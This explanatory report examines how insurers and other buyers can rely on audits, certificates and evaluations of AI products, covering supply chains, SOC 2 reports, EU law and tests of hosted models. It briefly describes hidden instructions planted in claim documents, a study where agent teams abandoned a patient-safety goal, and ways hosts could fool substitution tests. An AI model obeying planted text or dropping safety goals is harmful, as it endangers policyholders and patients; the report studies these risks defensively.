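# How buyers of AI products can rely on outside audits, certificates and safety evaluations

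## What does a business rely on when it buys an AI product?

AI assurance is the work of gathering evidence about an AI system, or about a company that makes one, and judging that evidence so that someone else can rely on the result. It includes certificates, audit reports, test results and accountants' opinions. Few businesses that buy AI products have the staff or the access to examine them, so they have good reason to want assurance from others. The assurance industry is young. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and reported that the quality of what they sell was unclear.

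Hardly any AI product comes from a single company. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that summarises doctors' visits, for which one organisation trains a general language model and another adapts it using records from two hospitals. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) tries to chart such ties across the whole industry. Starting from 36 model developers, it draws on more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations, which still leaves out private deals. The paper calls a company "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other's AI work depends on, and calls the recipient "downstream". Firms divide the work because specialising is cheaper, but this also divides responsibility for the finished product.

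### An insurer buys a claims agent

An insurer that wants to handle property claims faster might buy an agent, which is software that uses an AI model to carry out a series of steps instead of answering one question. The agent reads the claim form and the photographs, compares them with the policy, asks the policyholder for anything missing and drafts a decision. It pays small claims without waiting for a person.

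The insurer is the buyer. The vendor, which sells it the agent, has perhaps thirty employees and has never trained a model. Whenever the agent has to read or decide something, the vendor's software sends a request to a model trained by a leading AI company (the model developer). That model runs on the computers of a cloud company (the host), which returns the answer.

Claims Journal's September round-up, *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026), described four AI products on sale for claims work. One seller, Finch, had raised $4.5 million, though its first customers are not insurers but public adjusters, who handle claims on policyholders' behalf. Another, Shift Technology, said early adopters of its product report over 99% accuracy in assessing claims. An insurer cannot tell from the company's figure what counted as an accurate assessment or who measured it. The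 insurer may still have to answer for the purchase, because insurance regulators are starting to look at AI governance when they examine companies, as PYMNTS reported in August in *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026).

### What each link knows

A business that buys an AI product relies first on the companies that collect, write and label the training data. These suppliers know where the material came from, who labelled it and how carefully, but the model's developer sees only the finished dataset and whatever they chose to record about it.

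The developer, in turn, knows what it filtered out of the data, which tests the model failed along the way and which weaknesses it chose not to fix. European law requires it to share some of this information. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's text of the AI Act as of July 2026, a developer must document how it trained and tested a general-purpose model and what its evaluations found. It must give that documentation to regulators on request, but it can give vendors less, as long as they can get a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and meet their own legal duties. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents for vendors, which include the model's intended tasks, its licence, the formats it accepts and the type and origin of its training data, but not test results. Developers of freely licensed open models are exempt from both duties,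 unless the model is powerful enough to fall into the Act's systemic-risk class.

A voluntary code fills in some of the detail. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The *Model Documentation Form* that comes with the code has tick-boxes showing who receives each item. Vendors are told how the developer cleaned its data, but only the authorities are told how it obtained the data, what it did to detect bias and why it made its main design choices. A vendor can ask for more, and the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) normally gives signatories 14 days to supply whatever information the vendor needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, within the limits of trade secrecy. All of this applies to companies that build a model into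 a product, so an insurer that merely uses the finished agent gets nothing from the developer under Article 53 except a public summary of the training content.

The host knows which version of the model it is running, with what settings, and which requests it keeps on file, while the vendor sees the answers that come back. The vendor knows what instructions it gave the model, how many sample claims the agent got wrong, and which employees can open a policyholder's file, while the insurer sees a demonstration, a contract and a folder of documents. The insurer also knows some things itself, such as how closely its staff read the agent's drafts and how often they overrule them. The policyholder gets a letter and may not realise that software wrote it.

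The developer, in turn, has probably never heard of this insurer and cannot have tested the model on its policy wordings.

These links are roles, and one company can fill several of them; some cloud hosts also train models. But the general pattern holds well enough for Hopkins and colleagues to treat it formally. In their account, a component's maker usually knows its direct suppliers, sometimes knows their suppliers, and generally can't see the whole chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a stakeholder analysis from 2025, similarly says that people who use AI services often have a limited view of upstream processes, whether or not they pay.

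Relying on a chain of suppliers creates several problems. Two suppliers may have a connection that nobody downstream can see. For example, the developer may have trained the model on the same public collection of old claims that the vendor later uses to test its agent. The agent will then score well because the model has already seen the answers, and neither the vendor nor the insurer can tell. An upstream update can also break a product further down the chain, and the vendor may be unable to restore the old behaviour from its own side. Finally, Hopkins and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that explanations of an AI system's output become less accurate as the chain gets longer or wider. This is a problem for an insurer that has to tell a policyholder why it refused a claim.

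### Why buyers want outside evidence

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the standard economic account of markets in which the seller knows the quality of the goods and the buyer does not. Its example is used cars, whose quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so both could gain from any sale. But buyers see only the price. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The average car is then worth 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price. Cutting the price does not help, because the best of the remaining cars drop out and the average falls again, so no one trades at any price. The same problem can arise with AI claims agents. Suppose a careful vendor spends 100 on an agent worth 140 to an insurer, and a careless vendor spends 40 on an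 agent worth 50. An insurer that cannot tell them apart, and thinks each equally likely, will pay at most 95, the average of the two values. The careful vendor loses money at that price, so it cuts its testing or leaves the market, even though its care was worth more to the insurer than it cost.

Real markets do not usually vanish, and Akerlof listed the institutions that keep them going. Guarantees move the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying it again. Licences and certificates let a third party vouch for quality. A vendor with thirty employees has little reputation to lose and may not have the money to honour a serious guarantee, so its buyers rely more on certificates and reports than they would with a large supplier. These are useful evidence of quality only if a careless vendor finds them harder to get than a careful one does. Buyers also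 need a reason to trust whoever issues them. Akerlof made this point about schools, writing that an unreliable school's diplomas do little for its able students.

The insurer is worse off than Akerlof's car buyer in one respect. The seller of a used car has driven it and knows what it is like, but the AI vendor has bought a model it did not train and runs it on machines it does not control, so even an honest vendor cannot vouch for the whole product.

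### Who checks, and against what

The terms used to describe outside evidence mostly predate AI and come from product testing and accountancy. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC set out the general terms in *Conformity assessment* (2020), and accountants have their own. An assessor is any outside body that tests, audits or certifies.

| Term | Who checks | Against what | Resulting document |
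|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anyone with access to the model or product | A set of tasks or attacks, sometimes with no pass mark | Scores or a report of findings |
| Audit | An auditor | Criteria fixed beforehand | A report on how far the evidence meets them |
| Certification | An outside certification body | A published standard | A certificate, valid for a set time |
| Attestation report | An independent accountant | An organisation's claims about its own controls | A written opinion |
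| Accreditation | An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain | Requirements for a certifier's competence and impartiality | Formal recognition of the certifier |

A control is a rule, procedure or technical measure for preventing or catching a failure, such as a limit on who can open claim files.

The terms overlap less than everyday use suggests. An evaluator might report that the claims agent wrongly refused 4 of 200 sample claims and leave the insurer to decide whether that is acceptable. A certifier makes the decision itself and gives the buyer the result without most of the reasoning behind it. Accreditation concerns the certifier and has no direct bearing on the claims agent. "Attestation" is the most ambiguous term. ISO and IEC use it for any formal statement that something has met its requirements, which includes certificates, and they note that such a statement carries no contractual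 or legal guarantee by itself. Buyers mostly encounter the narrower sense used by accountants.

Each of these documents has a scope, which is the exact systems, versions, sites, period and risks that the assessor covered. The vendor's certificate may be genuine and still not cover the claims agent if the agent went on sale after the certifier's visit.

Assessments also differ in the assessor's relation to the product. ISO and IEC call checking first-party when the provider examines its own work, as when a vendor tests its own agent. Checking is second-party when it is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as an insurer running a trial before it signs, or a trade association running one on behalf of insurers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. The distinction depends on who controls the work; who pays for it is not part of the definition.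 A consultant who works for the vendor and under its direction is therefore still doing first-party checking, even if the report carries the consultant's name.

Writers on AI use these words more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts an assessment as third-party if the people doing it are outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that could include other employees of the same company. The paper also reserves "audit" for checks on a system's results, mostly after launch, and uses "assurance" for checks that also cover how it was built. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, uses "third-party AI assessment" as a general name for outside testing, auditing and verification. Because a report's label doesn't reliably show what the assessor did, an insurer does better to ask the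 three questions in the table.

### Three things a buyer may want to know

An insurer looking at the claims agent may want to know whether the vendor is well run, for example whether it restricts access to policyholders' files, keeps a record of changes, and has someone responsible for handling incidents. The usual evidence is a certificate that the vendor meets ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, or a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over security and related matters.

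The insurer may also want to know that the agent behaves well, meaning that it pays valid claims, treats similar policyholders alike and hands a case to a person when the paperwork is unclear. Only tests of the agent itself, run with the vendor's instructions in place and on claims like the insurer's own, can show this.

Or the business may want to know that the underlying model is safe, whoever uses it. An unsafe model might work around the limits its developer set, for example, or help an attacker break into computer networks. Developers and outside evaluators test leading models for such behavior, generally without a particular product in mind.

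People often mistake evidence for one of these for evidence for another, because the documents arrive in the same folder and all seem to be about whether the AI is trustworthy. A well-run vendor can sell an agent that misreads flood exclusions. The vendor's certificate is a reason to think it has a testing procedure and follows it, but doesn't show how well the agent did on the tests. A vendor whose agent does very well on sample claims can still let every contractor browse the files. And a developer may have spent months testing whether its model helps with weapons without ever testing it on an insurance policy.

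Good management is presumably connected in some way to good products. Kim and colleagues examine both, since they reason that each gives a useful but incomplete signal of quality. They acknowledge that they take the link between the two as a widely accepted premise, and that testing it rigorously would require long studies across many fields. Even if the premise holds on average, the insurer is buying one agent from one vendor, and can infer little about that agent from an average.

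An assessment can also cover the right product and still miss what the buyer cares about. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. According to CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An insurer could make the same mistake if its purchasing form has a single box for "AI assurance". Someone could tick the box because the vendor attached its management certificate, without anyone asking how the agent handles a claim.

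## Does trust in one supplier carry over to the next?

The folder the insurer gets from its vendor will probably include a SOC 2 report. But the vendor rents much of what makes the claims agent work, and the report may not cover the rented parts. The vendor chooses whether to include them when it commissions the report.

### How a SOC 2 report treats the vendor's suppliers

Accountants call this kind of supplier a "subservice organization". The host is the obvious one for the claims agent, because the agent cannot read a claim without it. *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, describes two ways to handle such a supplier.

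Under the carve-out method, the vendor leaves the host's controls out of the report and the auditor does not test them. The vendor must still describe what the host does for it and the types of controls it expects the host to have. The insurer might read, for example, that the vendor expects the host to encrypt claim photographs and restrict entry to its data centres, but the vendor's auditor has not tested whether the host does so.

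Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests controls at both companies and gives an opinion that covers both, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*. The insurer learns more this way, but the host has to let the auditor in, and a large cloud company has little reason to do that for a customer with thirty employees. The insurer should expect a carve-out, since few organisations use the inclusive method, according to Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a help page from the compliance-software company Strike Graph.

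Other kinds of accountants' report are stricter about suppliers. The US Department of Labor's *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans* (2022) compares SOC 2 with an examination of a company's whole cybersecurity programme. In that examination, management is responsible for every control in the programme, including those a supplier operates, whereas in SOC 2 management can exclude the supplier's controls.

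With either method, the vendor also lists the controls it assumes its customers operate, which accountants call "complementary user entity controls". Open Exam Prep's study guide *22.3 Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs* gives the example of a payroll company that may get the pay right only if its customer approves changes to the staff records and reviews the payroll before release. The insurer's equivalents might be cancelling the logins of staff who leave and having a person check a sample of the small claims that the agent paid by itself. If nobody at the insurer does these things, the insurer can be unprotected even if the vendor's report is accurate.

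Suppose the vendor rents the model through the host and has no contract with the model's developer. The table shows whose auditor has tested each company's controls, for each set of reports the insurer might hold.

| Link | Carve-out report only | Carve-out report and the host's own report | Inclusive report covering the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data suppliers | No one | No one | No one |
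| Model developer | No one | No one | No one |
| Host | No one | Host's auditor | Vendor's auditor |
| Vendor | Vendor's auditor | Vendor's auditor | Vendor's auditor |
| Insurer | No one | No one | No one |

No column includes an examination of the developer. The vendor's report doesn't extend past the host, and the host's report covers its own services, not how another company trained the model. The developer may also have a SOC 2 report, but the insurer has to know to ask for it, and it will mostly cover security.

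The insurer also has to review the host's report for it to be useful. The audit firm Schellman suggests asking whether the supplier's auditor gave an opinion without reservations, whether the auditor found exceptions that would affect the service, and whether the supplier's customers are carrying out the controls they are responsible for. The host's customer here is the vendor, so the insurer has to check that the vendor carries out the controls the host assumes it will, and that the insurer's own staff carry out those the vendor assumes they will.

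### Five links at 97 percent

Suppose the controls at each of the five links in the table have a 0.97 probability of holding for a whole year. This figure is only an illustration, since SOC 2 reports do not include probabilities. If failures are independent, the probability that all five links hold is 0.97⁵, or about 0.86.

Failures may not be independent. A rushed model release, for instance, could cause mistakes at the developer and the host in the same week. Suppose each link fails in three years out of 100. If no two links ever fail in the same year, there are 15 bad years, so all five hold with probability 0.85. If the links always fail together, there are only three bad years and the probability is 0.97. Every other pattern falls between these, so the insurer can put the figure between 0.85 and 0.97 without knowing how the failures are related. Independence gives a result near the bottom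 of the range because, at 3% each, two links seldom fail in the same year by chance.

A weak company that nobody has examined makes a bigger difference. If the developer's controls hold with probability 0.80 and those of the other four companies each hold with probability 0.97, the chance that all five hold drops to about 0.71, assuming independence. That chance cannot exceed 0.80 however good the other companies are, so a second, more thorough audit of the vendor would help the insurer little.

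Real chains can do better than this, because a later link sometimes catches an earlier failure. An adjuster who reads every draft may notice that the model has misread an exclusion. The insurer gives up that protection on small claims the agent pays without human review.

### When many buyers share a supplier

If failures come together, a single insurer has fewer bad years, which is mildly good news for it. Across many insurers, though, it can mean that they all have trouble at once. Suppose 100 insurers each use agents that depend on a developer with a 3% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If they use 100 different developers and the failures are independent, about three insurers will have trouble in a typical year, and the chance that all 100 will is practically zero. If they all use the same developer, the average is still three a year, but all 100 have trouble in about three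 years out of every 100 and none do in the rest.

Each insurer's risk is the same in both cases, so none has much reason to consider the difference when buying. But if an update makes the shared model misread a common exclusion, policyholders across the market get the same wrong refusals in the same week, and a vendor that could have compensated one insurer faces claims from all its customers.

A second vendor kept on standby also gives an insurer less protection if both vendors rent the same model. If the vendors use different models that fail independently, each with probability 0.03 in a given year, the probability that both fail that year is 0.0009. If they share a model, the probability is 0.03, more than 30 times higher. Sharing can also make safety evidence look stronger than it is. Three competing vendors may each attach the same developer's safety results to their bids, and an insurer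 may mistake these for three separate pieces of evidence.

An advantage of a shared supplier is that a single careful examination of the developer can serve all 100 insurers, none of which could afford it alone. But a buyer first has to find out that the supplier is shared, which private deals can hide.

### Why a sound model can make an unsound product

These calculations assume that the product works if every company's controls work. That assumption is risky for AI products, because a vendor changes how a model behaves by building it into a product.

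The vendor writes standing instructions, or prompts, that the model receives with every claim. Even if the model was cautious in the developer's tests, an instruction to settle claims quickly could make it pay claims it should have passed to a person. The vendor may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the vendor's own examples. If those examples are old decisions by adjusters who refused too many water-damage claims, the model will tend to refuse too many as well. Fine-tuning can also weaken behaviour that the developer trained in and tested, such as declining to reveal personal details, and the developer's test results will not reflect the change.

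Tools and data access raise the stakes of the same mistake. In a developer's test, a wrong answer may be only a line of text, but an agent connected to the payments system can turn it into money sent to the wrong person. An agent that reads documents from the public can also come across text planted to mislead it, such as a repair invoice with a hidden instruction to approve the claim. How much harm that does depends on which files and systems the vendor has let the agent reach. (The host can change things as well, by serving a different or altered version of the model.)

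Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model heavily enough to become the legal provider of the modified version has to document only the modification. A reader then has separate documentation for the original model and the modification, and neither has to cover how the modified model behaves as a whole.

### Teams of agents that act less safely than one

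*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested an unusually clean case of an unsafe system built from safe parts. The same task went to either one AI agent or a team of agents, all running on the same model. The developer had already trained that model to behave safely, so any difference came from how the work was organised.

In one task the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had a safety goal, to catch at least 95% of cases, and a business goal, to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals, so the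 agents had to decide which to give up, and by how much. Catching 95% of the 28 cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to $1,445 even if the program discharges everyone else.

In the basic team, a project manager split the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight programmers, who could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. On Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only about 5 on Opus 4.1 and 1 on Sonnet 4.6.

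Stronger models do not always make worse teams. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to trade page views against misinformation. This time, teams running on Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. In ten further tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, and the gap was clear on Opus 4.1 and smaller on most of the others. So a buyer cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on different work.

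Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. They used another AI model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. On the sepsis task, single agents' safety scores were 24 points higher than teams' on average across the five models. After the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation fits the news task less well, because there the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap on only one model.

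Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system. A group chat helped on some models. The best results came from making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, and having the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. Together, these changes raised the team's sepsis score by 32 points. On the news task, they brought teams to within a few points of a single agent on every model except Opus 4.6, where teams remained 8 points behind.

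The study is limited as evidence about products. It covers one company's models, and because the researchers deliberately made the two goals incompatible, it measures which goal the agents sacrificed, not how often they made mistakes. Still, it applies fairly directly to a vendor that builds its claims agent as a team, where one agent reads photographs, another checks the policy and a third drafts the letter. The developer's tests of a single agent would not predict how that team treats policyholders.

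This finding may also be a useful analogy for the supply chain, since auditing each supplier separately resembles reviewing each module, which did not reliably help. Unlike AI agents, companies have contracts and reputations to keep them careful. But the insurer could reasonably ask who, if anyone, tests the complete claims agent and has the power to stop its release.

### What European law makes each company pass on

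The EU's AI Act has rules for passing information along the supply chain. Most of them concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and medical devices. For insurance, the Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover as high-risk, but not property claims, so the claims agent as sold is probably not high-risk.

The insurer could accidentally make the agent a high-risk system under the AI Act. Article 25, reproduced with this year's amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives a company the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider if the company puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The insurer would meet the last condition if it began using the agent to price health cover.

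The vendor would then have to help. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act in July, lists what this includes where relevant, namely technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. That is much more than a buyer usually gets. However, the vendor owes none of it if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Vendors can easily add that sentence to their standard terms, and many presumably will.

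Article 25 also covers the vendor's own suppliers. The vendor of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open. The Act leaves the details to the two companies, so a vendor with thirty employees has to negotiate them with a leading AI company. The July amendments allow fines for companies that breach these duties.

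Buyers of high-risk systems also have duties under Article 26. They must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties are much like the customer-side controls in a SOC 2 report, but the law imposes them.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules, which include Articles 25 and 26, were due to apply from August 2026. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, so an agent that the insurer buys next year might never come under them.

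Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give vendors documentation about it. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It applies whether or not the finished product is high-risk, so for the claims agent it is the main source of information the law guarantees. The European Commission's list of minimum contents also includes the developer's acceptable-use policy, the model's size and architecture, the longest input it can take, and how it connects with outside software. A vendor needs these facts to build a working product, but they are of little use for predicting when it will go wrong.

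### What model cards add

Developers also voluntarily publish model cards, which describe a model for people who may use it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, with sections on intended uses, training and test data, performance across groups of people, and caveats. Leading developers now publish much longer versions, often called system cards, which report tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking and for behaviour such as deceiving users.

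A card may thus give the insurer test results that the law does not oblige the developer to give even the vendor. But the developer writes the card about its own model, so it is first-party evidence unless an outside evaluator did the testing. It usually describes the training data only in general terms, and it does not take into account this vendor's instructions or this insurer's policies. The insurer can use a card to rule a model out, for example if the developer reports that the model often follows instructions hidden in documents. Good results on a card are weaker evidence for accepting a model than bad results are for rejecting it.

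### Dividing the work between companies

A company that receives all these documents may still not know which controls it should operate itself. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix to settle that. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports that the current version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with a 320-question questionnaire. The matrix divides its guidance among five roles, which correspond to the developer, the host, the vendor, the buyer, and companies whose services sit between a model and the applications built on it. Some controls belong to one role and others are shared. *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, by Resilient Cyber, likens this to the shared-responsibility model in cloud computing, under which the host typically secures its machines and the customer secures what it runs on them.

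Buyers are responsible for more of the checking than many would expect. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells auditors to confirm that a buyer does not rely solely on its providers' audits and that it has its own use of AI independently assessed at least once a year. Auditors should also ask how the buyer keeps its assurance up to date when a provider updates or retrains a model, and whether the buyer has a fallback. For agents, they check that staff know what the tools can and cannot do before using them, and that someone assessed each tool's risks before approving it. An insurer could use these points as a checklist for its own link in the chain, which no auditor examined in any column of the table.

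At the other end of the chain, none of the matrix's five roles covers companies that collect or label training data, so the developer presumably has to supervise that work. Assigning a control also doesn't show that anyone operates it. A vendor can reach Level 1 of the Alliance's scheme by answering the questionnaire itself and submitting the answers to the public registry. Only Level 2 involves an outside audit.

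Clear ownership of each control may not be enough either. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, every module already had an owner, and the safety problems were in how the modules worked together. For the claims agent, the vendor is best placed to take responsibility for the whole system, since it controls the instructions and tools and can run everything together. But it lacks realistic claims to test with, and the insurer has years of them. The insurer could supply a few hundred old claims, with personal details removed, and ask the vendor to rerun them whenever the model changes. This would test the whole system, which none of the reports the insurer holds covers.

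## Is the model being served the one that was tested?

A model's test results help the insurer only if the host runs that same model in much the same way. Rerunning old claims whenever the model changes works only if someone notices the change, and the text the host returns doesn't prove which model wrote it.

### How the two can come apart

The most common cause is a new version released under an old name. Many developers let customers request a model by a general name that always points to the latest release, so the model behind the claims agent can change overnight without the vendor changing anything.

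Hosts also compress models by storing their weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model, less precisely. This is called quantization, and it makes the model cheaper to run. Accuracy often drops only slightly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that a large Llama model from Meta scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% when compressed. But a smaller Llama model dropped from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test, so a buyer can't assume that compression is harmless for its own task. A host could even run a cheaper model while billing for the expensive one, perhaps only when its machines are busy.

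Even with the same weights, a model can behave differently if its system prompt (its standing instructions) or the filters around it change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The software that runs the model can also have faults, and attackers can tamper with the model's files or the programs around it.

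### Comparing the host's answers with a reference

An outsider can look for such differences by comparing the models' answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed the method that later researchers have mostly compared their own methods with.

The auditor first chooses some prompts, ideally ones that resemble the buyer's work. Gao and colleagues used 20 to 25. The auditor sends each prompt about ten times to a reference copy of the model and ten times to the host, with the same settings, because a model's output is partly random. If the model is open (anyone can download its weights), the auditor can run the reference copy itself. For a closed model, the reference has to be the developer's own service or the host's answers from an earlier date. Comparing against earlier answers can show that the model has changed, but not whether the host was running the right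 model to begin with.

The auditor then runs a two-sample test, which estimates whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. Gao and colleagues measure the gap with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a score, k, for how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Theirs counts the positions at which both answers have the same token, which is a word or a piece of one. If y and y′ are answers from the reference and z and z′ are answers from the host, then

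MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E means the average over all such pairs. If the source is the same, answers resemble the other set as much as their own, and the result is close to zero.

Suppose the insurer describes a burst pipe in its prompt and requests a one-word answer, "pay" or "refer". k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reference returns "pay" three times and "refer" once, and the host returns "pay" once and "refer" three times. Within each set, three of the six pairs match, so k averages 0.5. Of the 16 pairs that take one answer from each set, 6 match, so k averages 0.375. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

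To find out whether 0.25 is large, the auditor pools the eight answers, splits them at random into two groups of four and recalculates the MMD. There are 70 ways to choose the first group, and 34 of them give 0.25 or more. Chance alone would produce a gap this big almost half the time, so the insurer can't conclude anything from it. With 40 answers from each source in the same proportions, the MMD is 0.48, and fewer than one random split in 50,000 gives a figure that high.

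In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues detected compression and watermarking (hidden marks in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. They detected every swap between models from different families and about three-quarters of swaps between closely related models.

### Why an honest host can fail the test

At the usual 5% threshold, an honest host fails one test in twenty by chance, so an insurer that tests every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more real changes.

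Another cause is that hosts use different settings for how much randomness they allow, how they penalise repetition and whether they add their own system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest hosts often leave these settings undocumented. The calculations also vary slightly with the chip and with the other customers' requests it is processing at the same moment. Cai and colleagues turned off random word choice and sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to their own copies of two models. The hosts' texts never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies.

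Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured the error rates of Gao's test on endpoints (each one model offered by one host) that they had set up themselves, so they knew which ones served the advertised model. The test wrongly flagged those endpoints 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutions. If 10 out of 100 endpoints served a substitute model, a test with those error rates would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about four of the other 90. About a third of the flags would be false, so a flag is enough reason to question a host but not to accuse it.

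### What audits of hosts have found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, covering four Llama models at nine hosts, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The 11 included all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon Bedrock's four, while every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. (The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together.) The researchers accepted either full precision or a common, mild form of compression, so that form alone should not explain the failures. The test couldn't identify the cause, but Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The models tested are long out of date, and the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is now.

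A host that wants to cheat can evade detection better than these hosts did. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed model into those from the original, the test did no better than chance once only 20% of the answers came from the compressed model. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the original model. Asking the model its name doesn't help much, because a system prompt can tell it to give a different one. Cai and colleagues concluded that no method based on software alone was reliable against a determined host.

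Several groups worked on partial substitution in 2026. *API-TAIL* is based on the idea that an honest host's unusual settings shift all its answers slightly, whereas a second model adds individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give. The auditor can therefore look for outliers instead of comparing averages, and the company reports that it can catch low rates of substitution with few queries. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of the traffic goes to the wrong model, and *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. Each paper tests its method on 16 models or endpoints. A cooperative host could make the job easier. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts statistical comparison with checks that use a shared "seed", the number that fixes a model's random choices, so that an auditor can repeat those choices instead of averaging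 over them.

The worst results come from unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 "shadow" services, which sell access to leading models without documenting where they get it, and found 187 academic papers that had used them. Of the 24 endpoints they audited at three popular services, 11 failed a test that identifies models from their answers to a set of crafted questions. At two of the services, the answers sold as GPT-5 looked more like those of a small open model. The study did not cover established cloud hosts, so these figures do not apply to them. But a discount could tempt a vendor with thirty employees and a large model bill, so the insurer should find out where the vendor buys its access.

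Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can pass an identification test and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though the identification test matched the right model at all three. A quality test can also miss a substitution. The small model that one reseller appeared to be passing off as GPT-4o mini scored within two points of the real one on a set of hard science questions and fell well behind only on competition mathematics. An insurer therefore needs to test the hosted model on the insurer's own insurance claims as well as check the model's identity.

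Watching a served model for changes over time is easier than proving which model it is. Some hosts return the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next words, which hold much more information than the chosen word. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and tracked these probabilities. They detected 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were to open models, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the hosts they asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

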